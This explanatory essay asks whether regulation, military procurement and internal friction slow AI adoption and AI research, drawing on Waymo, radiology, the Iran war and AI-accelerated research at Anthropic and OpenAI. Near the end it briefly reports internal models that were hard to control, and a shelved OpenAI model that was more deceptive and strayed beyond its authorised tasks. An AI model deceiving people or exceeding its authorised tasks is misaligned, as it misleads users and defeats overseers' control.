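By late 2026, Waymo was allowed to operate more widely in California than it did. In mid-August the state approved an expansion to 18 counties, and the company said it would move into them gradually. Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California from July to September, possibly because the fleet had grown faster than demand. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and its remote staff still helped a car about once every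 200 miles. Cost, demand and the remaining technical limits probably now restrict the Californian service more than the law does.

Elsewhere the law remains the main barrier. New York's governor proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February because the legislature would not support it. Driverless cars that are good enough for Los Angeles are probably good enough for Buffalo in summer, though perhaps not in snow, so friction explains more of the delay in New York than it did in Arizona.

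### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Makers have since brought many AI tools to market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, including 331 that year, and that 1,094 of the total were for radiology. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the total had passed 1,600 by September 2026.

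Demand for radiologists rose over the same period. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,478 radiology training places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, although fewer people applied. Mousa puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, more than 48% higher than in 2015. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models by 2025 and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast.

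The FDA has cleared few tools to work without a doctor, but Mousa gives two other reasons why radiologists have kept their jobs. First, most tools look for one finding in one kind of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data they were not trained on. Second, reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. By the bottleneck formula, instant reading would let each of them handle at most 56% more work. Demand could grow enough to absorb that, since the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, after hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made reading much faster. The 36% figure is old, though, and is probably too low for the many radiologists who now read scans from home.

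An approval does not prove that a tool helps patients, either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that only three of the devices had been studied for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Mousa describes an older tool that met almost no friction, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid doctors extra to use it from 2001. By 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted such software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

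Hospital executives and radiologists disagree about whether the law is the real obstacle. At the same event as Katz, the head of another New York hospital group said that when its AI clears a woman not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt to let AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients. Los Angeles County's head of radiology, who once worked under Katz, also called the idea unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the executives would save money and the radiologists would lose work.

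Europe may provide a better test. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first EU certification for AI that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them (Constantin 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and about 97% turn out normal, so the AI could save radiologists a lot of reading time. Under the certificate, at least one radiologist must still read every scan that the AI does not clear.

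Certification removed only one of the barriers. Vara says that screening programmes will not adopt the system "tomorrow", and that some countries' guidelines may not yet allow it. MedTech Dive notes that the company's main published study, of more than 460,000 women, compared two radiologists working with AI support to two working without it. Those with AI found more cancers, but the study did not test AI working alone. The people who write screening guidelines can therefore reasonably wait for that evidence, which will take years to collect. If they still refuse after seeing good results, the case for blaming the rules will be much stronger.

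### New rules for AI

Most of the rules above predate modern AI. Governments are now adding rules written for AI, and removing or postponing some of them. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and education. The main group of these duties was due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban is now in effect (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026).

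A postponed duty can still influence behaviour. Vara built its monitoring system partly to meet the Act's oversight requirement, well before that requirement applies. The system returns a clinic to full human reading if performance drifts. Uncertainty about future rules also affects companies. The FDA (2026) was still asking the public in August how it should regulate medical devices based on generative AI, so a company planning such a product has to guess what evidence the agency will want.

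Schools have moved faster, mostly towards prohibition. In September 2026 New York City, the largest school district in the country, announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all its students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026). New York had already banned ChatGPT from school devices and networks in January 2023 and reversed the ban four months later, so the new one may not last either. It also cannot stop children from using AI at home. Nobody knows how much learning such bans prevent. A Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect (Education Week, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, November 2026).

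### When one place opens first

Competition between countries or states has a mixed record of forcing them to loosen their rules. A common reply to all this is that it will do so for AI, because if one place lets people use AI freely, its firms will prosper and its neighbours will have to follow.

Covid vaccines are the best example of countries quickly following another's approval. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, the United States on 11 December and the European Union on 21 December. All three had access to the same trial and faced the same emergency, and voters could see on the news that people abroad were getting vaccinated.

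Driverless cars spread more slowly. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to get a permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona the next day. California kept requiring permits and in 2018 added one for cars with no driver inside. That year an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the governor suspended the company's tests. Allowing tests early can therefore also lead to an accident that makes other places more cautious. New York has not followed either state, despite having had years to observe them.

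Delivery drones took a similar time to gain acceptance. Rwanda let the American company Zipline fly blood to its hospitals from October 2016. US regulators did not let Zipline fly its drones commercially beyond the sight of human observers until September 2023, almost seven years later.

Europe has resisted growing genetically modified crops for three decades. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and modified varieties now make up more than 90% of the country's maize and soybeans. European farmers grow only one modified maize, mostly in Spain. Europe's rule against growing modified soybeans has survived competition, but farmers elsewhere now grow large amounts of them for European animal feed.

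These cases suggest that competition between jurisdictions works best for goods that can cross a border. If one country uses AI to design cheaper chips, the rest can buy them, and world output rises even if every other government keeps its rules. But a taxi ride, a hospital visit or an apartment has to be supplied where the customer is. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix can't serve riders in New York, so they take no customers from New York's taxi drivers. Dourado expects the rules to be strongest in his four sectors, and much of the output in those sectors is local in this way, so competition from other jurisdictions is weakest there.

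### Whether rules fall when they cost enough

Restrictive rules survive today, but some people think that fast growth would put an end to them. A country that gives up half a percentage point of growth to protect its planning system hardly notices. If AI allowed growth of 20% a year, a country that refused it and kept growing at 2% would have less than half the output of an initially equal rival after five years, and about a fifth after ten. Besiroglu argues that gains on this scale would create powerful incentives to remove or evade the rules, and that the people who profit from AI might gain enough influence to rewrite them. Clancy replies that this assumes AI has already become very powerful. If bottlenecks keep it weaker, the gains that would create this pressure will not appear. He expects countries to update their rules eventually, but through slow and messy democratic politics.

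The argument also depends on some country going first. Until a large economy grows at 20% a year, the loss from refusing is only a forecast, and politicians are used to ignoring such forecasts. The loss becomes visible when a rival is already growing faster. If a legislature then takes three years to act, most of the four years in Davidson's estimates will have passed.

Migration is the most serious counter-example. In a 2011 review, *Economics and Emigration*, the economist Michael Clemens found that estimates of the gain from removing all barriers to migration typically ranged from 50% to 150% of world output. Even if the true gain is only 10%, it is far more than most reforms could offer. Yet rich democracies have not opened their borders or copied the Gulf states, some of which built fast-growing economies with mostly foreign workforces.

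The size of the gain seems to matter less than who receives it. Most of the gain from open borders would go to migrants, who cannot vote in the countries they want to enter. New housing mostly benefits future residents, while existing owners worry about their views and home values. Housing rules do sometimes change. Auckland, in New Zealand, allowed denser building on about three quarters of its residential land in 2016, and permits for new homes roughly doubled within five years. Few other cities have gone as far, despite seeing the result.

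Resistance to AI should be weaker than resistance to migration, because voters themselves would get cheaper medical care and their governments would collect taxes on the growth. But the losses would fall on organised professionals such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, many of whom help write or enforce the rules that protect their work. A patient who might save $50 on a scan has much less reason to lobby a legislature than a radiologist with $520,000 a year at stake. That imbalance could keep a rule in place for years after most people would be better off without it. Such rules would not stop an AI company from using its own models to write software or design chips, because hardly any of that work needs a licence.

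## Do armed forces face the same delays?

Armed forces escape many of the rules that slow AI in hospitals and on roads, and war gives them an urgent reason to use whatever works. But they have slow procedures of their own. The United States takes more than 12 years on average to deliver a major new weapon, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Yet in early 2026 American forces used AI software to help strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Military power that requires only new software or a discovery can arrive sooner than the kinds that require a long building programme.

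### Why adoption can be slow or fast

Officials usually fix a weapon's requirements, cost and schedule at the start. Engineers then design it and build and test prototypes, and units train with it after delivery. By then, the software in the original plan may be a decade old. GAO found that the Pentagon was using a quicker route more often, which is supposed to take five years, but that some programmes had started on it with technology that was not ready. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) cites an augmented-reality headset for soldiers that was still not operational after three attempts in eight years. Delays from unready technology reflect missing capability rather than friction, so the 12-year average includes more than bureaucratic delay.

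Armed forces don't need a shipyard to deploy an AI model, but they keep secret data on networks cut off from the internet, and each network needs its own approved copy of the model and computers to run it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department could not train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Once a model is installed, commanders still have to decide who may act on its advice and train people to notice when it is wrong.

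Other conditions help armed forces move faster. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Many of the remaining restrictions are the military's own rules, which a minister can waive. Armed forces also have a stronger incentive to adopt useful tools. An army that ignores a better drone may within weeks lose soldiers to an enemy that uses it, whereas a hospital that delays a useful tool mostly harms its patients rather than itself. The pressure on armies is weaker in peacetime, because nobody can be sure whose methods are better until the two sides fight.

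### Money and reorganisation

In 2010 the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly spread at all. In his theory, an innovation's spread depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the unit cost and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organisational change can mean new training, new career paths or a new idea of what the force is for. Such change is easier for forces that experiment a lot and harder for old forces with a fixed idea of their main task.

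Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but air forces could carry the first ones on bombers much like those they already flew. Money and scientific skill therefore limited who acquired them more than military habit did. Suicide bombing costs little, but it conflicts with the way many established armed groups recruit and fight, so newer groups adopted it more readily.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. In 1918, Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*. Britain had the ships, the money and the experience of a world war. But that year it moved its naval aircraft and pilots into the new Royal Air Force, whose leaders cared more about bombing targets on land. The Royal Navy did not regain full control of its aviation until 1939.

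The American navy kept its own pilots. From 1925 Captain Joseph Reeves used the first American carrier, *Langley*, to test how many aircraft one ship could operate. His crews more than doubled the number by parking planes on the deck and speeding up landings. A 1926 law reserved the command of carriers for officers with aviation training, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. Japan went further in 1941 and combined six carriers into one striking force, which attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

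The attack on Pearl Harbor came 23 years after Britain commissioned the aircraft carrier *Argus*, and by then Britain had lost its lead in carriers. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book, describes how the Soviet navy later had the funds and experts but never built a carrier force to match the American one, partly because of the organisation such a force required.

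The theory predicts different delays for different uses of AI. A chatbot for staff paperwork requires little money or reorganisation, so almost any armed force can adopt one. Letting AI plan operations changes what officers do and which skills earn promotion. Old and successful armed forces should find these changes hardest, even if they can afford the best models.

### Electricity in war

Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI with electricity rather than with a carrier, because AI has far more uses than a carrier does. AI and electricity are both general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on many other inventions for their full value. *Engines of Power*, their paper, argues that such technologies change military power through many separate applications, most of which are not weapons. They also change it indirectly, by making industry more productive,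 and both effects take decades.

Radio is one of their main examples. They count from 1888, when the physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

| | First fitted | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 |

The fifty-year figure for air forces overstates the delay, since nobody flew a powered aeroplane until 1903. The American navy's adoption of radio is a clearer case of friction. The navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

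Ding and Dafoe also argue that electricity gave the greatest advantage to countries with strong electrical industries. Before the First World War, the Russian armed forces paid for research, trained scientists and bought a lot of electrical equipment, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and could not make the missing parts when war cut off imports. One of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. German commanders could read Russian marching orders, and their forces captured about 100,000 men.

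Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the failure without any theory about electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compare the two countries' submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Russia entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some of them as good as any abroad, so general backwardness cannot be the whole explanation. The test is sensible, but it covers only two countries and two technologies.

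Horowitz suggested in 2018 that if civilian firms continued to lead in AI, the technology might spread quickly to many armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is much easier than absorbing it. Their view weakens the fourth step of the continuity argument, because a country with a much stronger AI industry could gain a lasting military lead even if every country can buy similar models.

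They date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and suggest that, if it follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s. American forces were already using AI on a large scale in combat by 2026. This is consistent with the estimate, since navies first used radio in war only 16 years after Hertz's demonstration, but its wider effects still took decades. The forecast is weaker in assuming that AI will follow electricity's timetable, because one historical case is little evidence for that.

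### American directives and their results

Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said his department historically under-deployed AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to catch up. His strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) calls for an "AI-first" force and for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. It also starts seven projects, from drone swarms to office software.

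Much of the six-page memorandum is about removing friction. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not written into law, including rules on testing and network approval. An office that refuses to share data with the AI staff must justify the refusal within seven days. Contracts must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot forbid particular military applications. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Few civilian institutions could set aside so many of their own obstacles with one memorandum.

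The best-documented result is the spread of GenAI.mil, a portal that has offered commercial chatbots for office work and other tasks since December 2025. Mazol said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 used AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Only about 80,000 had used generative AI at the start of 2025. These counts are rough. That same week, another official said the portal had had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

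About 17% of personnel were daily users, according to Mazol's figures. Gallup found almost the same share, 16%, among American employees in August 2026. The department started late and caught up within a year, so orders from the top probably helped. But even with a race declared, the department used AI only about as much as civilian workplaces did.

Other projects went directly to people supporting operations. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during the Iran war, technical experts built prototypes of dozens of apps while working alongside staff at the command that moves American troops and supplies. Building a prototype next to its users avoids years of writing requirements, though many prototypes never enter regular use. The developers of another project, which was at an earlier stage in June 2026, hoped that AI agents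 would give commanders new target options within seconds, while critics worried about who would control the agents (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

### Combat in Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, is the main American AI system with a large role in combat. It combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, so it had been in development for nine years when the war with Iran started on 28 February 2026. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Harper reports that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, so war can evidently double the use of an existing system within months.

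Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack. Nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have struck without it. Heavy bombing does not require AI. In 1991, coalition aircraft flew more than 100,000 sorties against Iraq in about six weeks.

The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day but did not win the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months later. By July the American commander had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Choosing targets faster did not speed up later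 steps, such as forcing Iran to accept terms.

Supplies may become another bottleneck. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the department was very good at the tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains, and he questioned whether they could support such a pace of attack for months or years. Software can add a thousand names to a target list in a day, but replacing the missiles used to strike that many targets takes longer.

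Speed also left less time for checking. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that officials confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, which blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer recognised the danger from semi-autonomous weapons at home. Catalini and colleagues expect firms under competitive pressure to use AI whose work nobody has verified. Armies at war are under even more pressure, and their mistakes harm other people.

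### Ukraine and China

In Ukraine both sides have adapted far faster than a normal weapons programme allows. When Ukrainian gunners first used the American Excalibur guided shell, it hit its target about 70% of the time. Within six weeks Russian jamming had cut that to 6%, according to the defence analyst Daniel Patt's 2024 testimony to the American Congress. That year Russian forces began flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, and Ukraine was using its own within about a year. Ukraine made more than 2 million drones in 2024 and created a separate branch of its armed forces for them. By Horowitz's theory, the new branch should help because its officers have no older task to protect.

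Most of this adaptation involved cheap hardware, radio and skilled pilots rather than advanced AI. The clearest use of AI was software that guides a drone over the last stretch of its flight, after a person has chosen the target, so that jamming no longer stops the attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. That gain matters a great deal to a drone unit, but it did not decide the war. In the first four years after Russia's full-scale invasion, both sides changed quickly, and each usually copied or countered the other's new methods before they could produce a breakthrough, which fits the continuity argument well.

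China's progress is harder to judge. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, and a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found many civilian firms and universities among the suppliers in Chinese military AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, so China can draw on a large civilian AI industry, as Ding and Dafoe's theory requires. But contracts and parades show only that China is investing in these systems, not that its forces are using them. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have no recent experience of finding out in combat which new methods fail.

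### Codebreaking and cyber operations

Some military advantages need almost no deployment. In 1917 British codebreakers deciphered a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war. Ding and Dafoe consider this perhaps the most powerful effect of electricity on the First World War. It depended on a small team in London, while much of British industry still ran on steam.

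Cyber operations are similar. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010, and its makers did not have to reorganise an army to use it. Such attacks rely on the victim having already deployed computers, since a worm can only damage machinery that computers control. The attacker also needs to find only one weak link, as Jones argues.

AI produced a possible advantage of this kind in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist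 quantum computers.

The companies had told the American government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the country's most sensitive networks, had urged their operators to speed up the move to the new standards. Eight technology companies endorsed the call. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that British officials confirmed the discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in security companies rose. One American official said that people did not have to hoard food. The joint statement is strong evidence that encryption is not about to collapse, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026).

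Hardly anyone outside the two companies had used the models, but two governments, several of the world's largest firms and the financial markets reacted to them within a week. A capability can evidently begin to change the world before anyone deploys it, if people hear about it. If the companies or the government had kept the findings secret, this reaction would not have happened, and the rest of the world would have been less prepared.

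Defenders still have to replace their encryption, which is a very large deployment problem. They must find every device and program that uses the old methods, update it, and check that it still works with everything else. Some equipment cannot be updated. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) and the joint statement give these target dates for finishing the move.

| Organisation | Target | Earlier plan |
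|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Several years from now |
| Google | 2029 | Later than 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030 | 2035 |

The companies with the most AI expertise and modern software plan to finish about three years before the federal government. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the work would be hardest for critical infrastructure and organisations short of money and staff.

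Deployment friction can slow defence much more than attack. Suppose a utility has 10,000 devices that use the old encryption and can replace 100 a week. The job takes almost two years, and after the first year an attacker can still choose from 4,800 devices. The attacker needs no comparable programme. Replacement also comes too late for messages that someone has already copied. Tsai quotes an NSA warning that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to read later.

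Defenders were fortunate in several ways. They already had new standards to move to, because governments had spent years preparing for quantum computers. The companies that found the weaknesses reported them instead of exploiting them. And two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a lead of this kind may not stay exclusive for long. But that also means a hostile laboratory might repeat the work before defenders finish switching. The new standards may not be permanent either. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on two of them. Outside cryptographers called the attack impractical, but Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

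### Whether military change comes before economic change

AI could easily transform armed forces before it produces the growth that Christiano uses to measure takeoff, because military spending is a small share of world output. That share was about 2.5% in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If AI doubled what all that money could buy, the gain would be equivalent to a one-time 2.5% increase in world output, far less than a slow takeoff requires.

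The order in which military capabilities change will probably depend on what each one requires. Codebreaking, cyber operations and intelligence analysis need mostly models, computers and a few skilled people, so they can change first. Drones and targeting software can follow quickly in a war, even in a country whose civilian economy has barely changed. Superiority in ships, missiles or millions of robots depends on factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war, which was possible only because its industry could switch to mass production. If AI brings a comparable increase in weapons, it will probably do so alongside or after a transformation of manufacturing.

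This order helps the continuity argument less than it seems to, because the military capabilities that can change earliest are also the easiest for a small group to keep secret. They also work best against people who have not yet replaced their old systems. A government could gain a large advantage in reading and disrupting its rivals' communications while its own hospitals, factories and most of its army looked much as they had five years earlier. That would be a major military effect of intermediate AI, but the rivals might not know about it, so it would do little to prepare them.

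## Do the same delays slow the making of better AI?

A hospital that wants to use a new AI model has to buy it, connect it to patient records, satisfy an insurer and train its staff. The company that made the model can give it to its own researchers as soon as it works, without a customer, a licence or a sales contract. The friction reply depends on this difference, because if the same delays slowed AI research just as much, superintelligence would come later and everyone else would have more time to adapt.

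In the 2021 transcript "Yudkowsky and Christiano", Yudkowsky described an extreme version as a possibility rather than a forecast. In this scenario, DeepMind uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs, then has the next generation improve itself. Nobody outside the company has to adopt anything for this to happen.

Faster progress widens the gap between developers and everyone else. If most firms stay two years behind the best laboratory and that laboratory starts to progress twice as fast, their two-year lag will equal four years of progress at the old rate.

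### How much AI contributes to AI research

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Hardly any ordinary firm has reorganised its main work around AI so quickly.

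Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. When code takes little effort to get, engineers also ask for tools they would not have bothered to write themselves. The quality of the code is another problem. METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates from the nonprofit evaluator of AI models, reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard set of automated tests.

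Coding is also only part of research. If it used to take half of a researcher's time, then under the bottleneck formula even instant coding would only double the researcher's productivity, or raise it somewhat more if extra code can replace some of the other work. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic expects human review to become the next bottleneck if its staff cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

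Skill at choosing experiments is harder to measure than lines of code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret their results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

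They measured how efficiently a model used computing time:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach it.

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

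The speed-up is less dramatic on Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure, the quality of the models' final results regardless of how long they took. That quality doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The researchers had an AI examine 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a truly new component. The human experts produced none either, so the lack of novelty reflects the tasks as much as the models.

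The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, the multipliers of two other models fell by about half, though four is too few for a firm estimate. Because the experimenters set the problems, TasteVal does not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. Anthropic finds that Claude is still much weaker than the company's staff at choosing goals.

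Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if the three-month doubling continued and also held in full-scale research, the median date for superintelligence in one existing forecasting model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but if it proved correct, everyone else would have over a year and a half less time before superintelligence.

### Whether the models themselves improve faster

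A researcher can feel much more productive without the company's models improving any faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by about four. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, staff put the speed-up at about twelve times on average. These self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

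METR then studied Anthropic itself for 11 weeks, from August to October. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

The twelvefold and twofold figures can both be roughly right, because by the bottleneck formula, making 55% of the work twelve times as fast would double the pace of the whole. For example, an engineer can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for chips to run it on.

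METR's estimates varied widely, though, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when they included models from other laboratories, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Readers also cannot check the judgement. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

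The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, suggests another cause, which is training models to reason at length by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way, and coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models began to improve faster by a similar amount a year or so later, which might be the same gain arriving late. This is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, and METR itself thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

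OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Its loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, using a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

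*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss in those figures fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of 17% a year after it.

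Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. So even if loss is falling seven times as fast, that doesn't mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

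The record doesn't identify the cause either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. This explanation fits the timing without assuming that AI helped with the research. But it also shows that an obstacle inside a company can turn gradual progress into a jump. Christiano conceded that a similar jump could happen if researchers were slow to use AI.

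### Models that stay inside the company

More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

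The sources are anonymous and nobody has published a full measure of the gap between internal and public models, but there is public evidence that it exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model.

Some gap is normal, since a company needs time to test a model and prepare to serve it to millions of people. But OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised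 tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model.

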